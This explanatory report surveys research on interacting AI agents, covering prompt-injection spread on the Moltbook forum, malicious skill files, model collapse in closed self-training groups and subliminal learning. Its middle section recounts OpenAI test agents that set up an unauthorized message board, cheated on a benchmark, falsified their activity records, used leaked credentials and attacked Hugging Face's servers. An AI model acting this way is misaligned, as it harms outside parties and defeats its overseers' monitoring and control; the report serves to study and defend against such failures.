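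Later models' conversations drift toward different endings. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives approximate figures for each model from 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Model | Characteristic ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nothing but single emojis | 65% |
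| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nothing but single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nothing but single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that the bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The main topic also changed, from consciousness in about 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations to uncertainty in half of Mythos Preview's. But copies of the same model still tended to end their conversations in the same way, which varied by model. The comparison doesn't cover models newer than Mythos Preview.

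This drift lasts only if an agent saves some of it to memory, so it is not socialization. But it can lead two copies, after a long conversation, to agree completely on something far from where they started without learning any new facts, and in that case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### When mixing models helps

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that building a group from different models, rather than copies of one, may not bring real variety. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average cosine similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Different models sometimes even used the same words. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from competing companies, both advertised a phone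 case with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The models worked separately, so conversation could not have made their answers alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, or training on text written by other models, as possible causes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity well above the 0.11 that is typical of answers to unrelated requests. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In a comparable measurement by Jiang and colleagues, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, two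 to three times that share. The models are therefore more alike than the request alone explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

It is also unclear whether the models are more alike than people are. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 recent models compared it to a river in 80.5 per cent of their answers, and 43 of the models from the earlier study did so in 90.2 per cent. But people have made the same comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

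For a group of agents, similar prose matters less than similar mistakes, and neither study measured mistakes. The earlier formula gives a way to think about them. When *n* agents' errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging those of

*n* / [ 1 + (*n* − 1) *r* ]

independent agents. Thirty agents with *r* = 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of additional agents would bring that to more than two. Lowering *r* to 0.1 raises the figure to 7.7. Mixing models helps to the extent that it lowers *r*, which an operator can check by giving the candidates problems with known answers and seeing whether they fail on the same ones.

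The members must also be accurate enough. Suppose three agents decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always err together, the group is also wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the group is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. But if the third agent is a different model that is wrong half the time, the group is again wrong 20 per cent of the time. It then does no better than one good agent, and with a still weaker third member it does worse.

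Voting suits questions that most members are likely to get right. When one success is enough and can be verified, as with a program that has to pass a test, even a weak but unusual agent is worth including, because its failures use only computing time. In a hidden profile, a mixed group could still agree on the wrong answer after discussion, because the problem is how members use what the others know. Lai and colleagues also leave open whether agents on different models would distrust or deceive one another.

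Operators who have only one model can vary what its agents read and how they begin. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. This cut the most common idea's share of the answers that contained a clear idea from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. An operator can also have each agent write down its facts and its answer before the discussion starts. The group may still converge on a mistake, but the operator will have a record of who disagreed and why.

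## How do harmful instructions and behaviour spread between agents?

Agents can copy honest mistakes from one another, and an attacker can use the same channels to spread harmful instructions deliberately. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. The danger is greatest when the same agent reads text from strangers, holds private data and can take actions.

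Some agents can't avoid this combination. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a market-research agent whose job requires it to read industry forums. It may also exchange messages with other agents inside the company, which would treat it as a trusted colleague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that exposure is built into a forum for agents, since whatever one agent writes becomes another agent's input. Some injected text also includes instructions to pass it on, so it can spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

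### A simple model of spread

Suppose that *m* agents read what an affected agent writes, and that each of them has a chance *p* of following the instruction and passing it on. Each affected agent then affects, on average,

*R* = *m* · *p*

others. Starting from one agent, the expected number of newly affected agents after *k* rounds is *Rᵏ*, so the spread grows if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

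With 30 readers and a 5 per cent chance that each passes the text on, *R* is 1.5. The tenth round adds about 58 agents, bringing the total to 171. If agents read the forum every four hours, ten rounds take less than two days. If the chance is 2 per cent, *R* is 0.6, and the outbreak reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, agents, including the first. A modest change in how easily a model is fooled can therefore determine whether an attack dies out or spreads through much of the forum.

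An outbreak can also die out by chance. If the number of agents that each affected agent affects in turn follows a Poisson distribution, an outbreak with *R* = 1.5 still dies out early about 42 per cent of the time. A few attacks that failed to spread are therefore weak evidence that a forum is safe.

Unlike people in an epidemic, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a given text may fool almost all of them or almost none. A widely read post can also harm thousands of agents even if none of them passes anything on. In that case *R* is zero, and the damage depends only on how many agents read the post.

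### Moltbook's open database

In Moltbook's best-known security failure, researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to read and change the site's entire database without fooling any agent. They found it within minutes while browsing the site like ordinary visitors. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million access tokens, each of which was enough to take over an agent's account. Some of the conversations contained keys to the owners' accounts with other companies, such as OpenAI, so the damage could have extended beyond the forum.

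Anyone could also edit any post. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an attacker could have changed a post after someone had checked it and found it harmless. In the spreading model, an attacker could start with the largest possible *m* by rewriting whatever post most agents were reading.

Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January 2026, three days after the launch, and Moltbook closed the last gap within three hours. Wiz does not report any malicious use, but at least one other researcher had found the same problem independently.

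### Unsafe skill files

Snyk (2026), another security company, audited Moltbook's own skill file in March and rated the risk as medium. The file contained instructions for agents to act on other users' posts and messages, and to fetch further instructions from the internet and follow them. An agent that obeyed would follow whichever version was online at the time, even if its owner had read and approved an earlier one.

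Other skill files were malicious from the start. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 14 fake skills on ClawHub, a library for OpenClaw agents. The skills were presented as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the user's computer, and one reached the library's front page. On Moltbook, *When Agents Talk* (2026) found a post inviting agents to install a "master skill" from an outside website, and another urging them to use their access tokens to upvote certain posts.

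### How many posts contained injected instructions?

*Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) provides the most widely quoted count of prompt injections. It identified 506 among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first 72 hours. This is 2.6 per cent of the posts, or 2.2 per cent of posts and comments together. There were fewer different attacks, because one account had posted the same text 60 times.

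Even at this small share, an agent that reads 20 posts has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one injected post (1 − 0.974²⁰), if injected posts are as likely as any others to appear in its feed.

Higher figures measure something broader. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt an agent to act, but the method looked for commands and imperative words, which also appear in friendly technical advice. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classed 12.8 per cent of 370,737 posts as adversarial, in a collection where about a third of the posts were duplicates.

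Much of the hostile material came from a few accounts that people had set up to post it. *When Agents Talk* attributes 7,179 hostile or manipulative posts to two spam campaigns on 31 January. Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this way. These posts are therefore not evidence that agents become hostile by socializing. Spam and cryptocurrency promotion also quickly displaced the early manipulation, so the 2.6 per cent figure should not be applied to later months.

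### Did other agents obey?

Counting injected posts measures only how often attacks are attempted. To test how agents respond, researchers at Zenity, a security company, published Moltbook posts with links to a harmless site of their own. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 separate agents visited the site within a week, although crude injected commands worked poorly.

The test shows that a stranger could get many agents to do something outside the forum. But opening a link can be reasonable, and a count of visitors leaves out the agents that read the post and ignored it, so *p* can't be calculated from it. The visitors also didn't pass anything on as part of the test. *Behind the Prompt* reports reproduction numbers above 1 for Moltbook agents, but its data were public posts, comments and profiles, which can't show whether a reader followed an instruction. It is unknown whether any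 harmful instruction on Moltbook had an *R* above 1.

Harm could also spread if developers trained models on the forum's posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook text. The model became less accurate and less aligned, but training on the same amount of Reddit text did similar damage. The researchers raise more specific concerns that a model might learn leaked passwords and keys, and that the forum's many links to itself could lead future data collectors to gather more of its text.

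Better engineering could have prevented some of Moltbook's problems, but not all of them.

| Problem | Where it lies | Would a better-built forum remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open database and editable posts | Moltbook | Yes |
| No limit on how many agents one person registers | Moltbook | Partly, since a person can use several identities |
| Instructions that can change after the owner approves them | Moltbook's skill file | Yes |
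| Fake skills | ClawHub, where agents and owners find skills | No |
| Agents that put keys in messages | The agents and their owners | No, though private messages would leak less often |
| Strangers' text reaching agents that have private data and tools | Any open forum | No |

### A message board that OpenAI had not planned

Harmful behaviour can also spread without an outsider trying to spread it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to communicate. The main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood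 Research.

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. Most of the agents later involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

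On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents could use. Others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

More than half of the messages shared information or ideas, and many others were questions or requests. The agents exchanged code, results, warnings about experiments that had gone wrong, and login details they had found on the internet. Most of what they exchanged was about ways to cheat on the test.

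### How the messages changed what agents did

The clearest change came on 11 July, when the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The quick rise came after one agent confirmed a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced it, though some agents may have taken part only briefly. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

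METR found one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. But such objections rarely limited what agents did. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. Some agents reported problems to the board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

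The agents also developed norms. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work, and expected one another to comply. Before replacing another agent's missing file, one agent looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and went ahead only when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But enforcement was uneven, and another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan.

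Some agents even ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest of the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. These agents were as loyal to their group as the agents from Lai and colleagues' party, but here they were helping an attack on outsiders.

A technique spread more easily when other agents could use it with little work. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of their own activity records before the practice became common. It became common after another agent posted a ready-made package with instructions. METR eventually found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the entries it found were small, obvious tests. METR is not sure why the earlier discoveries didn't spread, but the lack of a convenient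 package is a plausible reason.

False beliefs also spread. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the answer. Newcomers picked up this belief from the board, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up.

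### Why did they attack Hugging Face?

METR infers that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. It used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
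| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions. The two explanations overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both the solution and how the scorer had treated it. METR lacked time to check the classifications in detail, and much of its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

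Most of the agents already had the same goal, and they learned of a promising way to achieve it from the board. Only a quarter cited an assignment or a division of labour, so obedience to injected commands is not the main explanation. A post on the board could also reach every agent at once, without passing from one to the next. The spreading model therefore describes this incident poorly, and filtering out hostile instructions alone would not have prevented it.

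The incident shows what communication can do among agents that have a task and a strong reason to cheat, so it is a poor guide to how agents would behave when socializing without a task. There was also no comparison group without a board. Communication can't have created the willingness to break rules from nothing, because in May an agent had already used a stranger's leaked Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. But METR judges that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

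The habit of communicating had also spread through training. According to OpenAI, agents in training had been leaving one another notes in the same kind of internal service since May. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing the service, but the research model had trained while such a board existed, and deleting the messages did not change its weights. Its agents restarted on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages again within a day. In one of the model's training runs, serious cases of unauthorized communication became much more common as training went on. OpenAI believes the agents were generalizing from authorized teamwork, in which they had earned reward for collaborating with other agents.

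### OpenAI's response

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that by early July its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, nearly a week after the attack ended, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

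OpenAI then removed the shared service from the research environment where the agents ran, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Its August report describes stricter isolation for risky tests, with separate layers of protection so that a single flaw would not let an agent escape. OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to training and tests of its most advanced models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

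Two of the changes directly concern contact between agents. OpenAI plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels, and it is writing rules that would trigger an investigation when agents coordinate without authorization.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true of this incident, but the company improved its detection methods with the benefit of hindsight. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in disguising even though they tried to falsify records of their actions. The monitor would have less evidence if a future model left its plans out of its written reasoning.

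## Can a closed group of agents that train one another stay safe?

Most of the agents described so far kept the same weights while they interacted. In a closed group whose members also train on one another's outputs, changes build up in the weights without any outside correction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that such a group cannot stay safe. They claim that no society of agents can meet three conditions at once:

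- **Continuous self-evolution:** the agents keep learning and improve their strategies and knowledge through interaction and reflection.
- **Complete isolation:** the agents depend on no human annotation or other outside intervention.
- **Safety invariance:** the agents stay reliable and aligned with human values throughout.

Softmax expects aligned groups to correct themselves, but if the claim is right, groups that train only on their own outputs will not.

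### The derivation

Wang and colleagues treat an agent as a set of probabilities, one for every text it could produce. Let π(*z*) be the probability that a text *z* would have under an ideal human standard, and *P*ₜ(*z*) its probability in the group's training material in round *t*. Nobody can write π down, but almost all of its probability lies on a set of safe texts. The measure of safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

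*D*(π ‖ *P*ₜ) = Σ π(*z*) log [ π(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*) ]

It is 0 if the group matches the ideal and grows as the group neglects texts that the ideal favours.

In each round, the group pools its members' outputs, may filter them by a rule of its own, and draws *N* texts from what is left. Every member then trains to make those texts as likely as possible. Isolation means that the group's next state, Θₜ₊₁, depends only on its current state and chance, and not on π. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

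*I*(π; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π; Θₜ)

where *I* is mutual information, or how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. The group can keep or lose what it knew about that standard at the start, but it can't learn more.

Losses come from sampling. If a kind of safe text *A* has probability *P*ₜ(*A*), the chance that the sample contains no example of it is

(1 − *P*ₜ(*A*))ᴺ ≤ exp(−*N* · *P*ₜ(*A*))

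When *A* and everything similar to it are missing, nothing in the training maintains them. Wang and colleagues assume that the expected probability of *A* in the next round is then at most

(1 − η) · *P*ₜ(*A*) + *r*

where η is a number between 0 and 1 and *r* is a remainder. As *A* fades, its probability passes either to unsafe texts or to safe texts that were already common. *D* grows in both cases, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a loss of safety.

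The table illustrates the sampling step with invented numbers. In each round, a group draws a sample of 1,000 texts, and its agents then reproduce the frequencies in that sample exactly.

| Safe response | Share at the start | Expected number in the first sample | Chance it is missing from the first sample | Chance it is gone by the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help build a weapon | 0.3% | 3 | 5% | 60% |
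| Telling someone to call an ambulance | 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 84% |
| Correcting a false rumour | 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% | 92% |

A response that has gone missing cannot return, because no agent produces it any more.

### Model collapse

Rare outputs disappear in this way whether or not they concern safety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They proved that if each generation of a model copies the frequencies in a finite sample from the previous one, eventually every later generation will produce the same single output.

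They also ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly. But that version trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

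Later studies disagree about how much human data helps. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on this growing mixture still does worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a large enough share of real data kept training stable, but also a result in which mixing did not prevent collapse. Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* identifies at least four phenomena described by the term, from errors that grow without limit to convergence on one or a few outputs.

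### Which assumptions carry the conclusion?

Isolation alone doesn't make a group less safe. Under the inequality, the information in the agents' state about human standards can't increase, but it can stay the same, just as documents in a locked archive keep their content.

Sampling doesn't favour unsafe texts either. In the example above, the advice to call an ambulance disappears 84 per cent of the time, but when it survives, its average share rises to about 0.6 per cent, so the average across all cases stays at 0.1 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues showed that an output's chance of being the last one left equals its share at the start. So if 99 per cent of a group's texts are safe at the start, the group will end up useless, repeating a single text, but that text has a 99 per cent chance of being safe.

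Drift can even make a system too cautious. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes an AI judge that trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. After each round, it accepted fewer texts from the same set, until it rejected nearly all of them.

The measure *D* does not capture this distinction because a loss of variety counts as a loss of safety. Suppose the ideal is to give two safe answers equally often. A group that gives one of them 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent has a divergence of 1.61. A group that gives each of them 45 per cent of the time and a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.11, so it counts as safer by this measure even though it gives harmful answers and the first group does not.

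The decline therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a response fades when it and its neighbours are missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues neither derive this assumption nor estimate η. It is plausible in some cases, such as when agents set one another arithmetic problems, because they may never encounter a dangerous request and so get no practice in refusing. But the assumption doesn't apply if similar examples remain, and refusing one kind of request may be enough to maintain the habit of refusing others. The remainder *r* also matters. Repeating the bound leads to *r*/η rather than zero, so a rare response could level off at a low share.

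Wang and colleagues announce an impossibility, but in their formal corollary they claim only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether a group can stay safe without human input.

### How fast, and how much outside data?

The theorem does not give a speed. If a neglected response loses 1 per cent of its probability per round, that probability halves in 69 rounds, or in about seven if the loss is 10 per cent. Sampling alone is slower. If a group draws *N* texts each round, the chance that two randomly chosen texts are of different kinds falls by a fraction 1/*N* per round. The group therefore loses half its variety in about 700 rounds if it draws 1,000 texts each time, and in about 70,000 rounds if it draws 100,000. *A Probabilistic Perspective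 on Model Collapse* (2025), which models the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, adds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

To see what outside data could do, let a fraction *g* of each round's training data come from people, and let *p* be the share of refusals in that data. If refusals otherwise fade at the rate η, their share settles at

*g* *p* / [ 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − η) ]

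With η = 0.05, a tenth of outside data keeps refusals at 69 per cent of *p*, but a hundredth keeps them at only 17 per cent. A little outside data therefore prevents complete loss, but how much safety it preserves depends on how fast the group forgets. The data must also contain refusals. Unrelated data, such as football results, would end the group's isolation but would not train the agents to refuse dangerous requests.

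### Experiments on two systems

Wang and colleagues tested two groups of agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner agent wrote problems for a solver agent, and both trained by reinforcement learning on the results. In the other, an agent discussed a topic with all the others each round and stored a summary in memory. The researchers measured how often an automated attack got the agents to comply with 50 harmful requests, and how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tested truthfulness with 817 questions.

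In the reinforcement-learning system, attacks succeeded more and more often, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and truthfulness fell. The memory system became vulnerable to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply, perhaps because the summaries repeated and reinforced mistakes.

A starting score of 3.6 out of 5 means the agents already gave quite harmful answers under attack. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group that received outside correction, so they can't tell whether isolation caused the decline or whether any 20 rounds of training would have.

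It is also unclear how isolated the agents were. The questioner and solver follow the design in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which gets its knowledge from an external search engine. The memory system follows the one in *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also uses outside search and rewards agents for matching known correct answers. Wang and colleagues do not report whether they removed these outside sources. Even if they did, the systems don't fit the derivation, which assumes that a model is trained to reproduce sampled texts. Reinforcement learning works differently, and saving a summary to memory needn't change the model's weights.

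Other experiments show similar declines in agents that did have outside feedback. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software repairs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It then refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. The weights had not changed, so removing the saved strategies would presumably restore the refusals. In another of the paper's tests, models became gradually less safe over 200 steps of training on coding tasks they had set themselves.

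*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that even harmless experience made agents less safe, especially experience focused on carrying out tasks. *SEABench* (2026) compared each self-evolving agent with one that doesn't evolve, which Wang and colleagues had not done, and found that the evolving agents were significantly more vulnerable.

The software agent had real tasks from outside its own group, but those tasks didn't reward it for refusing. What the feedback measures may therefore matter more than whether the group is closed. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The ratings come from real people, but they measure customer satisfaction, not the interests of the business.

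### What the Moltbook examples can show

Wang and colleagues also call Moltbook a "representative closed multi-agent ecosystem" and interpret several of its threads as signs of decay. In one, agents joined the crustacean religion and wrote doctrine for it. In another, some agents added details to a plan for destroying civilization, which they called hypothetical. In a third, an agent proposed a language of 256 logical symbols, and others suggested improvements.

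These threads show that agents will play along with bad ideas, but not that the agents became less safe. Each example is a single thread, and showing decay would require comparing the same agents over time. Moltbook is also not a closed group, because its agents have owners, instructions and internet access. Nobody has shown that their models train on the forum's posts. An earlier finding that Moltbook agents barely influenced one another also makes a shared decline less likely. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that even where agents do influence one another, conformity can lead a group into harmful positions without any retraining.

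Some of the interpretations are also doubtful. When an agent posted what looked like a secret OpenAI key, others warned readers not to use it and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues call this a collusion attack, although the advice was sound. They attribute one agent's repeated generic praise to mode collapse, but a simple script would also post the same praise repeatedly. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests judging posts by whether they have real causes and effects, but neither is known for most of these threads.

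### Subliminal learning

When agents train on one another's outputs, one agent's trait can also spread to others through text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and train a student model on those. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is more likely to name the cat than it was before this training.

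The results of Nief and colleagues suggest that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and that the student learns to reproduce those numbers by taking on the preference. In the original work, the student took on the preference when both models came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. A group of copies of one model would therefore be especially exposed to this kind of transfer.

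The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a technique called LoRA, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent without it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a stronger version of the method does work when all the weights are trained, so LoRA is not the whole explanation.

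A student can also pick up more worrying traits from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess test that a model can win only by tampering with the game. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher steered towards cheating tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model without that training. Students of teachers that had not been steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent.

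In that experiment the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Agents on a forum exchange only text, but text was enough to pass on a skill in another experiment. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher skilled at that task.

Subliminal learning can spread a harmful trait through the group only if a member already has it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines the direction of the change and the data determines its size. Good traits might therefore spread in the same way. But someone checking the agents' messages for harmful content would see only lists of numbers.

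### The proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy but did not test any of them.

| Remedy | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Outside verifier | Fixed rules or human reviewers remove unsafe and false texts before the agents train on them |
| Checkpoints | Every few rounds, operators compare the agents with the original model and restore an earlier version if they have drifted too far |
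| More diversity | Operators make the agents' outputs more random or add some real-world data |
| Forgetting | Operators weaken older knowledge in the weights or delete unsafe and unreliable memories |

Making outputs more random could do harm. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied models that keep adding their own outputs to their training data. They proved that without enough outside data in each round, a setting that makes outputs less random eventually leaves only a few of them, while one that makes outputs more random eventually makes a large set of them equally likely. For a language model, the second result would mean gibberish. Weakening an agent's older knowledge is also risky, because its original safety training is among the oldest things it has learned.

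A verifier that works for a long time must be very accurate, because even rare misses add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that a classifier, which can only estimate whether a change is dangerous, must block most useful changes to keep its total risk low. A verifier that can establish that a change is safe doesn't face this limit.

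Of the remedies, checkpoints are the most interesting for the theory, because the group could have kept a copy of the original model from the start, and comparing agents with it requires no new information from people. The derivation excludes such a copy only by assuming that every agent retrains in every round. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* counts a fixed verifier as an external signal, so whether a group that uses one is still "closed" depends partly on the definition.

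*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a program can rewrite all of its own code, some sequence of changes can remove any safety rule in that code, including the part that checks the rule. The program may never make those changes, but guaranteeing that the rule stays in place requires a check that the program has no permission to edit. Operators who keep a copy of the original model for comparison would therefore have to store both the copy and the comparison software where the agents can't change them.

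## What limits and oversight would open-ended interaction need?

A copy of the original model, stored where the agents can't change it, helps operators notice slow drift. But a group can fail even when every member works as its developer intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three such failures. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but still get in one another's way, like the 18 game-building agents at Anthropic that each started a branch with the same name. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when three agents sabotaged one another over a choice of programming language. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in price-fixing.

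Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures: private information, small changes that spread through a network, selection for undesirable traits, feedback between agents that keep adapting to one another, difficulty making credible promises, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new opportunities for attackers. Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't remove the danger, because agents whose owners have opposed interests may still come into conflict.

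*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that overseers should therefore watch groups as well as single models. The researchers think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally capable. In their small-scale example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator assembles a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. A developer who tested each agent separately would miss this ability. The researchers want overseers to track the hardest tasks that groups can complete, and to look for clusters of agents that stay together and interact heavily.

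The patchwork hypothesis is speculative, but there are reasons to monitor groups of agents even if it is wrong. In the naming game, populations developed a bias that their members did not have at the start, and METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved things together that one agent probably could not have.

### How permeable should the boundary be?

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked how separate agents' dealings with one another should be from the human economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. Its permeability is how much events inside it and events in the outside world can affect each other. People can design such an economy, or it can grow by accident as companies adopt agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect one to emerge by accident and be highly permeable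 unless somebody intervenes.

They consider an agent economy fully sealed off from the human economy useless, because its value depends on what it does for people. But a very open one could spread its crises to the human economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading programs. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, would be a partial barrier. They also recommend pilot projects with a limited purpose, such as running a university campus's energy grid.

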